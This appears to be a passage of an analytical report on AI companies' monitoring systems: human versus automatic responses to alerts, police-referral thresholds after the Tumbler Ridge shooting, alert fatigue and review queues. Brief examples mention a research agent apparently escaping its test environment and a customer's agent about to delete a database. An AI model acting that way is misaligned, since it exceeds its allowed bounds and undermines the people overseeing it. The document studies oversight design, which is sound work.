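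None of these experiments tested people who review alerts about AI agents or misuse. Those reviewers usually see far more false alarms than radiologists do, so they could learn to dismiss alerts instead of deferring to them. But an alert in OpenAI's internal system must pass four automated layers before it reaches the people who respond, and a reviewer who knows this may hesitate to overrule it.

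A reviewer who defers to the monitor even some of the time can suspend many more innocent users. Suppose a monitor flags 100 accounts for suspension, and 20 of them are real cases. A reviewer who judges each one independently, and is right 90% of the time, suspends 18 guilty users and 8 innocent ones on average. If the reviewer instead follows the monitor in half of the cases, those averages rise to 19 and 44. In both scenarios, the company would report that a person had approved every suspension.

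Reviewers may be less likely to accept a monitor's wrong conclusion if they make their own decision before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but people liked the most effective designs least. A company can check its own reviewers by adding harmless cases to their queue, labeled as flagged by the monitor, and counting how many the reviewers clear.

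### Choosing an arrangement

The evidence suggests that, for each alert, a company should consider how much time there is to respond, whether someone can undo the response, whom a false alarm would harm, and whether the reviewer has information that the monitor lacks.

The company should first consider whether a person has time to decide before the harm is over. If not, the company can only respond automatically or not at all. If there is time, the need for approval depends on how easily the company can undo the response. A paused agent can usually resume, so pausing it before anyone reviews the alert does little harm even when the monitor is wrong. A public accusation should wait for approval because it is nearly impossible to take back.

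The third consideration can override a simple comparison of losses. A company that wrongly pauses its own agent bears the loss itself and can decide how many mistakes to accept. A user whose account it wrongly closes never agreed to that risk, which is a good reason for a person to review the case first. But the review protects the user only if the reviewer has useful information, such as the account's history or the user's explanation. If the reviewer sees only the monitor's summary, the review adds delay and may make the decision seem fairer than it is.

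These considerations lead to different arrangements for four common alerts:

| Alert | Time before serious harm | Undoing the response | Who pays for a false alarm | What a reviewer could add | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply appears to contain instructions for making a weapon | None once the user has read it | The user can rephrase the request | The user, slightly | Little | Fully automatic: block the reply |
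| A customer's agent is about to delete a database | Seconds | The customer can release the command | The customer, who has to wait | Whether the customer wanted the deletion | Action first: hold the command |
| A research agent seems to be escaping its test environment | Minutes to days | Staff can usually resume the run | The company | Which tests staff had planned | Action first: pause the agent |
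| An account seems to be running a slow investment fraud | Days or weeks | The user gets the account back but not the lost work | The user | Complaints, payments and the user's explanation | Approval first: review before suspending |

Blocking a reply is the clearest case where a person doesn't need to decide first. A company that handles ten million conversations a day can't have a person check each one, and a mistaken refusal usually wastes a minute of the user's time. Someone should still review a sample of blocked replies afterward, because the same mistake repeated thousands of times can keep an entire profession from using the model.

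For the research agent, a reviewer's extra knowledge can mislead as well as help. The responders who investigated the scan of OpenAI's research network in June 2026 knew about the hacking test, information the security tool lacked, and this gave them an innocent explanation for an early sign of the breach. Before letting an agent resume, a reviewer should therefore check whether the test permitted the flagged action, not just whether a test was under way.

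The suspected fraud is harder because victims may lose money during the review. The company could automatically block the account from messaging new people for a day, which it can undo, and have a reviewer decide by the end of that day whether to suspend the account. If nobody decides by then, the restriction should end unless there is new evidence. Otherwise an innocent user could remain restricted because the company has too few reviewers.

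Some responses, such as reporting a user to the police, are too harmful to automate even when time is short. A person should decide whether to take them, though human review did not settle the right response in the Tumbler Ridge case.

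## Deciding when to report a user to the police

A referral is a company's report of a user to the police or another authority. A mistaken referral may send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a story, while failing to refer a user may allow a planned attack to go ahead. The best-known case is a failure to refer, from Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

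In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI banned the account. But the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not tell the police.

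About eight months later, in February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school. After the attacker was publicly named as Jesse Van Rootselaar, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and reported it to the police.

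OpenAI has not published the conversations. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported, without disclosing its sources, that OpenAI had closed one of the shooter's accounts because she asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real mall. It also reported that she had received tactical advice through the second account, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). If the report is accurate, the conversations that reviewers saw involved a real location, but not the one she attacked.

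Three separate steps could have gone differently:

| Step | Result | What could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor scores the first account | Correct alert | No change needed |
| Reviewers decide whether to refer the user | Ban without a referral | A lower threshold for referrals |
| OpenAI looks for new accounts by banned users | Second account found only after the attack | Better matching of accounts to people |

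A more sensitive monitor would have made no difference to the first account, since the monitor had already flagged it. The people who reviewed the alert applied their own, higher threshold. The failure with the second account was different, because OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back did not catch this one. O'Leary did not explain whether the account ever set off an alert for violence.

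### How OpenAI changed its rule

OpenAI's earlier policy allowed a referral to the police when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The attack came eight months after the reviewers' decision, so they may have been right that nothing was imminent.

Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if someone will notice when it does. A doctor, for example, can ask a patient to come back in a week. But after OpenAI banned the account, it could see what the user did next only if it recognized her in a new account. A company that won't report a threat until it is imminent, but bans the user in the meantime, is unlikely to see the evidence it is waiting for.

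In the letter of February 26, 2026, O'Leary described a more flexible rule, which lets OpenAI refer a user to the police when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under this rule OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

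According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that part of the change came before the shooting. Some news reports, however, presented the rule as a promise made after the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, for example, reported that OpenAI would "now" notify authorities even if the user gave no target or time.

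OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still describes the standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Taken literally, this would exclude an attack eight months away. OpenAI's experts presumably now treat some users as an imminent risk even when there is no sign of when they might attack, but outsiders can't tell from the wording which users those are.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. That could help with cases like the second account, if the monitor missed it, but it would do little for cases like the first. If OpenAI lowers the automated threshold without changing the referral rule, reviewers will read more conversations, most of them harmless, and apply the same standard to each.

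### What one missed attack can show

The Canadian government considered the decision not to report the account a failure, according to Engadget. In hindsight that seems right, but the case does not show how low the threshold should have been. That depends on how many other users looked equally dangerous in June 2025 and never hurt anyone.

Suppose OpenAI had lowered its threshold just enough to include this account. The table gives two invented possibilities:

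| | Few similar accounts | Many similar accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Additional users referred | 20 | 5,000 |
| Users who would later attack | 1 | 1 |
| Users referred who would never attack | 19 | 4,999 |

In both cases, the public would have learned that OpenAI had flagged a future killer and not told the police. But the lower threshold would have led to over 250 times as many mistaken referrals in the second case as in the first.

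Police may also fail to prevent an attack after a referral. If they would succeed one time in four, the second possibility means about 20,000 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented. If preventing an attack saves eight lives, mistaken referrals would cause as many deaths as were prevented only if one in 2,500 of them led to a death. The real rate is probably much lower, so even a very low threshold might be justified if we counted only deaths. The case against such a threshold depends more on other harms, such as wrongful arrests and people who stop asking for help.

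OpenAI has the records to replace these invented numbers with real ones. It could apply its current rule to every account it banned for violence in June 2025 and count how many it would refer to the police. O'Leary gave the result for only one account, which was already widely known.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the evidence. A reviewer who knows that a user later killed someone will find it easy to see a plan in conversations that could have passed for morbid fiction. To test the new rule fairly, OpenAI could remove the names from old cases, mix the dangerous ones with harmless ones and give them to reviewers who don't know how any of them ended. The cases would have to be less famous than this one, so that reviewers don't recognize them.

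### Whether a lower threshold would save lives

People who plan attacks often tell someone. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks from 1974 to 2000. Their 2002 report on the Safe School Initiative found that in 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets. These findings support OpenAI's decision to stop expecting users to spell out a plan, because a rule that requires an explicit threat would miss many attackers.

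The police may know things the company doesn't, such as whether the user owns a gun or whether a neighbor has complained. A conversation that slightly concerns a reviewer could worry an officer who has been to the user's address before. A company should therefore require less certainty before reporting a user than it would if the police had nothing to add.

However, the school study looked only at people who did attack. It is evidence about recall but not precision (both defined in the first section), because it can't show how many students said similar things and did nothing.

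A 2004 field test that began with threats instead of attacks had very different results. The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues followed 188 threats that students made in 35 Virginia schools. School teams quickly settled 70% of them as jokes or remarks made in anger, and investigated the other 30% more thoroughly. As far as the principals knew at the end of the year, no student had carried out a threat. With no attacks in 188 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and the schools' actions may have prevented some violence. But a company that reported every user who made such a threat would be sending the police mostly to people who were never going to act, as expected from the low base rate of violence.

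Police visits can be dangerous, especially for people who are ill or frightened. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman, during a wellbeing check. The police said she had approached him with a knife. Such deaths are rare, but an officer responding to a report of planned violence has more reason to expect danger than one doing a wellbeing check.

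The harm from reporting that is hardest to measure is to people who stop confiding in anyone and so never get a police visit. The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. After a 1976 court ruling in California, many US states began to require therapists to act when a patient threatens someone. *Doing Their Duty*, a 2014 paper by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. The comparison can miss many other differences between states, and a chatbot is not a therapist. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence.

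Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the company did not contact the police about users who threatened only themselves, and ChatGPT directed people with suicidal thoughts to professional help, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. This reduces the risk that someone in despair will avoid asking for help. It works less well for users who are also a danger to others, such as Van Rootselaar, who killed herself after the attack. A reviewer who classifies such a case as self-harm could miss the threat to other people.

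This evidence favors a lower threshold for investigating a user than for telling the police. The Virginia schools looked into every threat, investigated the serious ones more thoroughly, and did not call the police about all of them. An AI company can similarly send cases to trained experts on fairly weak evidence and refer a case to the police only if the experts remain worried. But the company knows much less than a school does. A teacher can talk to the student and call the parents the same afternoon, while a reviewer may have only a transcript and an email address.

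### What OpenAI has disclosed about its referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Its letter to the Canadian government mentions hundreds of millions of users, so the police heard about roughly one user in a million, or fewer. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not disclose:

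- how many users or conversations it had screened
- which countries or agencies received the referrals
- how many concerned threats against specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compared with earlier quarters.

OpenAI also gave no count of referrals that turned out to be mistaken. Without these figures, we can't tell from the number 200 whether the threshold is far too high, far too low or about right. A rise next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, since it could come from an increase in violent users, a better monitor or a lower threshold.

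OpenAI said the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One covered a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, citing the BBC, described how police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. He was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

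Those dates put the arrest around June 20, so the referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. It also can't show how often referrals succeed, just as Tumbler Ridge can't show how often a decision not to refer is wrong. Nobody knows whether the man would have attacked anyone, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious flaw. A message such as "yes, the second one" is unclear without the reply before it, and investigators need the replies to see whether the user or the model brought up an idea, or whether the two were writing a story. Sending both sides reveals more of a private conversation. A company can limit this by leaving out unrelated topics, but it should include both sides of any exchange it considers dangerous.

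OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says it will include data and anonymized examples, but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

The most useful addition would be for the police to tell the company, for each referral, whether they found preparations for violence, found a person who needed medical help, found no danger or never located the user. None of these outcomes proves whether an attack would have happened. But if the police found no danger in 190 of 200 cases, the company would have good reason to examine its threshold. If they found weapons and plans in 150, it would have reason to suspect that it was missing other dangerous users.

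### Anthropic's two referrals

Two of Anthropic's referrals became public in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both, based on press accounts of police records.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned the account and reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. By early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

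About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitor flagged the messages, people reviewed them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so even a strict rule would probably have covered them. We therefore can't learn much from these cases about when Anthropic would report a less explicit user. Anthropic's spokesperson said the San Francisco referral showed the safeguards working as intended, but it came more than three and a half days after the threat. If the monitor flagged the message promptly, human decisions took up most of that time, which is far too long for a threat that names a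 person and a weapon.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic's published policies state what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or by what threshold. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. A company could keep its exact threshold secret and still publish who makes the decision, how quickly, and how many referrals it makes.

The diary explanation shows why this matters to ordinary users. Many people write in a diary about things they would never do. If they don't know what leads to a report, some will assume that anything they write could lead to one.

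### Steps between a ban and a referral

A company that has only bans and referrals to choose from will use one of them in cases where neither fits. OpenAI now has several other steps, described in its April post and by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*:

| Step | When OpenAI takes it | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| End the chat | The user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone | Nobody |
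| Pause the account | ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason | Parents of teenagers, once OpenAI finishes a planned alert |
| Ban the account | The user tries to use ChatGPT to plan or carry out violence | Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's |
| Investigate in depth | There are signs of serious real-world harm | Outside experts, in difficult cases |
| Make a referral | There is an imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

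OpenAI announced the automatic ending of chats in October 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether it calms people down or drives them to another chatbot. Users can appeal a ban, which lets an innocent person explain. They get no such chance before a referral to the police, because a warning could help a real attacker hide evidence or act sooner.

In April OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support. A relative or friend can often do more than a police officer, because they can visit, remove a gun from the house or persuade the user to see a doctor. But the person closest to the user may also be the target, as in the Brazilian case, where the alleged plan was to kill a son. The company should therefore check whom the user has threatened before it alerts anyone in the family.

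None of these steps fully solves the problem that a company can't see what a user does after it bans them. When a company bans a user over violence but doesn't report them, it could keep the case open for a set period, such as a year. If the same person opened a new account, reviewers would read the old case alongside the new conversations. Repeating the behavior after a ban is stronger evidence than the activity on either account alone, and it might have justified a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case even under the old rule. This approach requires the company to keep data about people who have committed no crime, so it should delete each case's records when the period ends.

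When a user names a target and claims to have a weapon, a person at the company should decide within an hour, at any time of day, whether to report them. When the signs are weaker, an expert can take a day to read the user's whole history. OpenAI has promised to establish direct contacts with Canadian police, which should save time once it has decided to report someone. Without such a contact, a referral could end up in the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did.

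### Canada's proposed law

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers chatbots. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in early December and could change.

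As introduced, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users to the police. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this requirement "almost certainly" a direct response to the shooting. It might not have applied in that case, because someone who asks about attack scenarios hasn't necessarily expressed an intention to carry one out.

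The bill would also require each company to give a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The company would have to report how many notifications it made, which agencies received them and the circumstances of each. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The public version would leave out the circumstances, and anything else that could harm an investigation.

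People have criticized the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed it but said that it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Her government is suing OpenAI over the shooting, as are survivors and witnesses. In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable.

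Critics concerned about privacy fear that the bill would turn chatbot companies into intermediaries between users and the police. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, in the Epoch Times, argues that the duties are unclear and that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give companies a strong incentive to be cautious. The bill sets no penalty for failing to make a referral, so the pressure to report more users would be indirect. It could still be considerable, because missed attacks usually get more news coverage than needless police visits.

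The proposed disclosures would do little to correct that imbalance. The bill would require companies to disclose how many times they notified the police, but not specifically how many of those users turned out to be harmless. The government could add that requirement by regulation. Without it, neither the regulator nor the public could tell whether a company that doubled its referrals had prevented more violence or only sent the police to more innocent people.

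## Keeping alerts within what responders can handle

Every alert gives a company's reviewers another case to read, and every referral gives the police another one to check. When too many arrive, responses get slower and worse, or stop. People call this alert fatigue, a term that covers three different problems. Responders may have too little time for each alert, which is the only one of the three that hiring more reviewers solves. They may have learned to distrust alerts because most are false. Or they may take every alert seriously and still overlook real cases because they almost never see one.

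### Too little time per alert

Hospitals have some of the best records of alarm overload. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm from 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 187 per bed per day were audible, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 of the abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false.

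*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that reacting to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. This figure doesn't show that patients got worse care as a result. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue.

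Many studies ask nurses how tired of alarms they are. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample is small, and how nurses say they feel about alarms may differ from how they respond to them.

In a 2015 study at a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed their responses to alarms. The more alarms needing no action a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Because the study measured behavior, it is better evidence than a survey, but it doesn't show whether the nurses were too busy or had stopped believing the alarms.

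*From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organization gets roughly 100 security alerts a day and the largest get close to 1,000, although other counts run well above 10,000. Some AI monitors produce far fewer. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents averaged about seven moderate alerts a day in its first five months, which a small team could handle.

### Distrust of unreliable alerts

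People respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability.

In the first section's example, 80 of 1,079 alerts were correct. Reviewers who responded to a random 7.4% of those alerts would reach about six of the 80 real cases. Actual reviewers should do better, because they can glance at an alert before deciding whether to pursue it. But a glance may not be enough when the signs of misuse are spread over a long conversation.

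Security analysts complain about false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The practitioners blamed many of the alarms on legitimate activity that matched the detection rule, such as an administrator running an unusual but approved program. An AI company gets alerts of this kind when its own staff test a monitor.

A 2023 experiment by Layman and Roden tested whether the false alarm rate affects analysts' performance. One group classified simulated security alarms that were 50% false, and another classified alarms that were 86% false. The second group took 40% longer and its precision was 47% lower, but it did not miss significantly more real attacks.

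The lower base rate alone could explain the fall in precision, because an analyst who accepts 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first condition and 39% in the second. The clearest effect was therefore on speed. The experiment may also have been too short for people to develop the distrust that comes from months of false alarms.

### Missing what rarely appears

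Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to answer "no" more readily.

Some of those misses may have been mistaken keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that an AI company should give reviewers an easy way to reopen a case they have just dismissed.

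Slips probably don't explain the results from experts, however. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer.

Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for people who read chat transcripts or agents' logs. If it is, reviewers of a low-precision monitor's alerts will miss some of the real cases it flags, in addition to those it fails to flag. For example, if a monitor flags 80% of real cases and reviewers miss 30% of those, only 56% of real cases are caught.

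### How a queue slows down

A team can have enough reviewers for the average day and still respond very late. In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive at random, the time each one takes varies at random, and the team handles them in order of arrival. On average, an alert then takes this long from arrival to completion:

time in days = 1 / (alerts the team can handle per day − alerts that arrive per day)

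For a team that can handle 100 alerts a day, around the clock, this gives:

| Alerts per day | Average time to completion | Average number of unfinished alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 9 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 |
| 100 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The work takes an average of 14.4 minutes per alert in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 80 to 99 alerts a day is an increase of less than 25%, but it makes the average response time 20 times longer. Alerts sometimes arrive in clusters, and a team with almost no spare time takes a very long time to catch up. More uniform work would shorten response times. If every alert took exactly 14.4 minutes, the average response time at 95 alerts a day would be about 2.5 hours instead of 4.8.

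A lower threshold can therefore delay the response to events that the monitor was already catching. Suppose eight of the 80 daily alerts are real, and a lower threshold adds 19 alerts, one of them real. The company catches a ninth event but responds to each of the other eight almost 23 hours later, a total delay of about 182 hours. If every event does the same harm per hour, the change is worthwhile only if the ninth event would otherwise have continued for more than about eight and a half days. A fraud might well last that long, but an agent's attack on a network could be over by then.

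The company can avoid most of this delay by having the team always handle the original 80 alerts first. Those alerts would then take an average of 1.4 hours, barely more than before, while the 19 weaker ones would take about five days. Five days is acceptable for a suspected fraud that unfolds slowly, but too long when an agent is deleting files.

Meeting a short deadline, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes for its most serious alerts, requires even more spare capacity. In this model, about two thirds of alerts take longer than 30 minutes even at 80 alerts a day, and 90% do at 95 a day. Under a default-pause rule, the company would pause most flagged activity because nobody had finished checking it. The most serious alerts need their own responders, or at least priority in the queue.

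Averages also hide the worst days. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a paper on network intrusion alerts, argues that sudden surges cause the most serious failures. If a team that can review 100 alerts a day receives 300 in one day, it has 200 left over. Clearing that backlog takes ten days if 80 new alerts arrive each day, and 40 days if 95 do. A company should plan who else can review alerts during a surge, which could follow the release of a new model or a coordinated attack.

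### The surge at the CyberTipline

The closest AI case is a sharp rise in reports to the CyberTipline, the US hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the hotline and passes reports to the police. US law requires online companies to report suspected cases there. According to NCMEC, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

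About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. After people reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items, Amazon confirmed 4,376 as child sexual abuse material, a precision of 0.4%, and retracted the other reports. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company had used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything.

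That threshold was reasonable for deciding which files to remove from the training data, because losing a harmless picture hardly matters to Amazon. Using it for reports as well was a mistake. A false report takes up the time of people outside the company, so reporting a file should require stronger evidence.

Police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports, even the correct ones, because Amazon gave no information about a suspect or location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her team had been "really clear" with Amazon about this. NCMEC couldn't pick out the real cases either. The reports included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, and NCMEC learned of the false positives only in January 2026, according to Pfefferkorn's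 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

Without Amazon's share, at most about a quarter of the AI-related reports from 2025 could have been useful to the police. NCMEC has not published how many were useful. More than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. In another 133,000, AI's role was not explained, although the police may have been able to investigate some anyway.

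It is less clear that Amazon's reports delayed work on urgent cases. Staff can quickly set aside a report that contains almost nothing, and probably waste more time on one they have to read before rejecting. NCMEC complained of "major workflow issues" when TikTok and Discord, which are not primarily AI companies, sent material unrelated to child exploitation. Police also rated more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on as unusable, but they may be more likely to comment on bad reports.

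OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day, up from the figure of about 75,000 that Pfefferkorn gives for the first half of 2025. Some reports are updates or concern the same user, so we can't tell from the increase how many more offenders OpenAI found.

The quality of reports has improved, however. In August 2026 NCMEC told the Senate Judiciary Committee that eight large companies, including Amazon, were sending "more actionable" reports, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check items found on the public web before it reports them. At an assumed ten seconds per item, checking all of the 2025 reports would have taken one person about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half, which is a modest amount of work for a company of Amazon's size.

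### Grouping and ranking alerts

Grouping duplicates can greatly reduce the number of items people have to review. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique, and only 28% of the videos were, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC's software recognizes files that staff have already labeled, so staff can concentrate on new ones that might show a child who is still in danger.

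Meta (2026) said in a letter to the committee's chairman that combining copies of viral content into single reports contributed significantly to a drop in total reports in 2024. The drop doesn't show that investigations became faster. Grouping can also hide new information, because a familiar image on a new account may lead to another offender. A grouped alert should therefore list every account involved and return to the top of the queue when an important account is added.

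The queue arithmetic is a good reason to rank alerts, provided that the ranking is accurate and the software follows it. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a lower-priority category for less serious sexual messages to children. NCMEC was supposed to keep these reports out of the direct queue of specialized police units, but in January 2026 Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC had been sending them there for roughly four months. Meta says that fixing the error cut the reports those units received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. Tracing a few test reports to their final recipients could have revealed the error on the first day.

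### Adding context

More context can make each alert quicker to settle, though it doesn't reduce the number of alerts. If it cuts the average handling time from 14.4 to 12 minutes, the team's capacity rises from 100 to 120 alerts a day. At 95 alerts a day, the average time to completion then falls from 4.8 hours to just under one hour.

More context can also make an unusable report usable. NCMEC originally found more than 90% of the 2025 reports from X.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, impossible to act on because they included too little information about the user. The company later resubmitted all its past reports with better information. Meta's software sometimes classified users who claimed to be adults as children, but its reports didn't explain why, so police couldn't get court approval to request records. Meta rewrote the explanation and began including at least 30 messages from the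 conversation.

When an alert flags an AI agent's action, the most useful context for the reviewer is probably the agent's task, its permissions and the actions just before and after the flagged one. A full log of 10,000 commands could slow the reviewer down, so the alert should show the relevant part and link to the rest.

### How automated review can hide misses

An automated first review reduces the load most, as the two-stage monitors in earlier sections showed, but it also makes some misses harder to find. Suppose a monitor sends 1,000 alerts a day, 20 of them real. An automated reviewer dismisses 920, including four real ones, and passes the other 80, including 16 real ones, to human reviewers. This raises the precision of the alerts they review from 2% to 20%. They have more time for each alert, find more real cases and trust the alerts more, but no one reads the four real alerts dismissed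 each day.

The usual measures of overload won't reveal when automation wrongly dismisses alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an *uninvestigated rate*, the share of alerts that nobody has made a decision on. This is a good measure for a team of people, but if a company counts each automated dismissal as a decision, the rate can drop to zero even when many of the dismissals are wrong.

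People should therefore read some of the dismissed alerts. If they read 15 of them at random each day in this example, they will find a real case about once every 15 days. If these audits joined the same queue as live alerts, they would raise the team's load from 80 to 95 alerts a day and quadruple the average response time, so reviewers should do them only when no live alert is waiting. The company can find mistakes faster by sampling dismissed alerts near the threshold and planting known incidents, as with the monitor itself.

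### Keeping reviewers attentive

Planted cases can also help human reviewers. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people miss fewer rare targets afterward. This was largely because people became more willing to say "yes", so a company that tries this should expect more false alarms too.

A few planted cases a day can make alerts worth catching much more common. If two of 80 daily alerts are real, adding seven planted cases would raise the share worth catching from 2.5% to about 10%, but it would also raise the average response time from 1.2 hours to a little under two. Raising the share to half would take 76 planted cases a day, far more than the team could handle, so short training sessions are a better way to give reviewers that much practice. Planted cases must also carry a hidden label that stops the company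 from suspending a real user or calling the police over one.

The evidence for rotating staff is weaker. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. This supports short shifts for anyone who watches a screen and waits for something to happen. Reviewing alerts is more varied, and uncertain cases keep reviewers thinking, so their performance could decline more slowly. A company can test this by comparing how many planted cases its reviewers catch early and late in a shift. Reviewers who look at abuse images need regular breaks regardless, because the work is distressing.

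### Retiring alerts that nobody acts on

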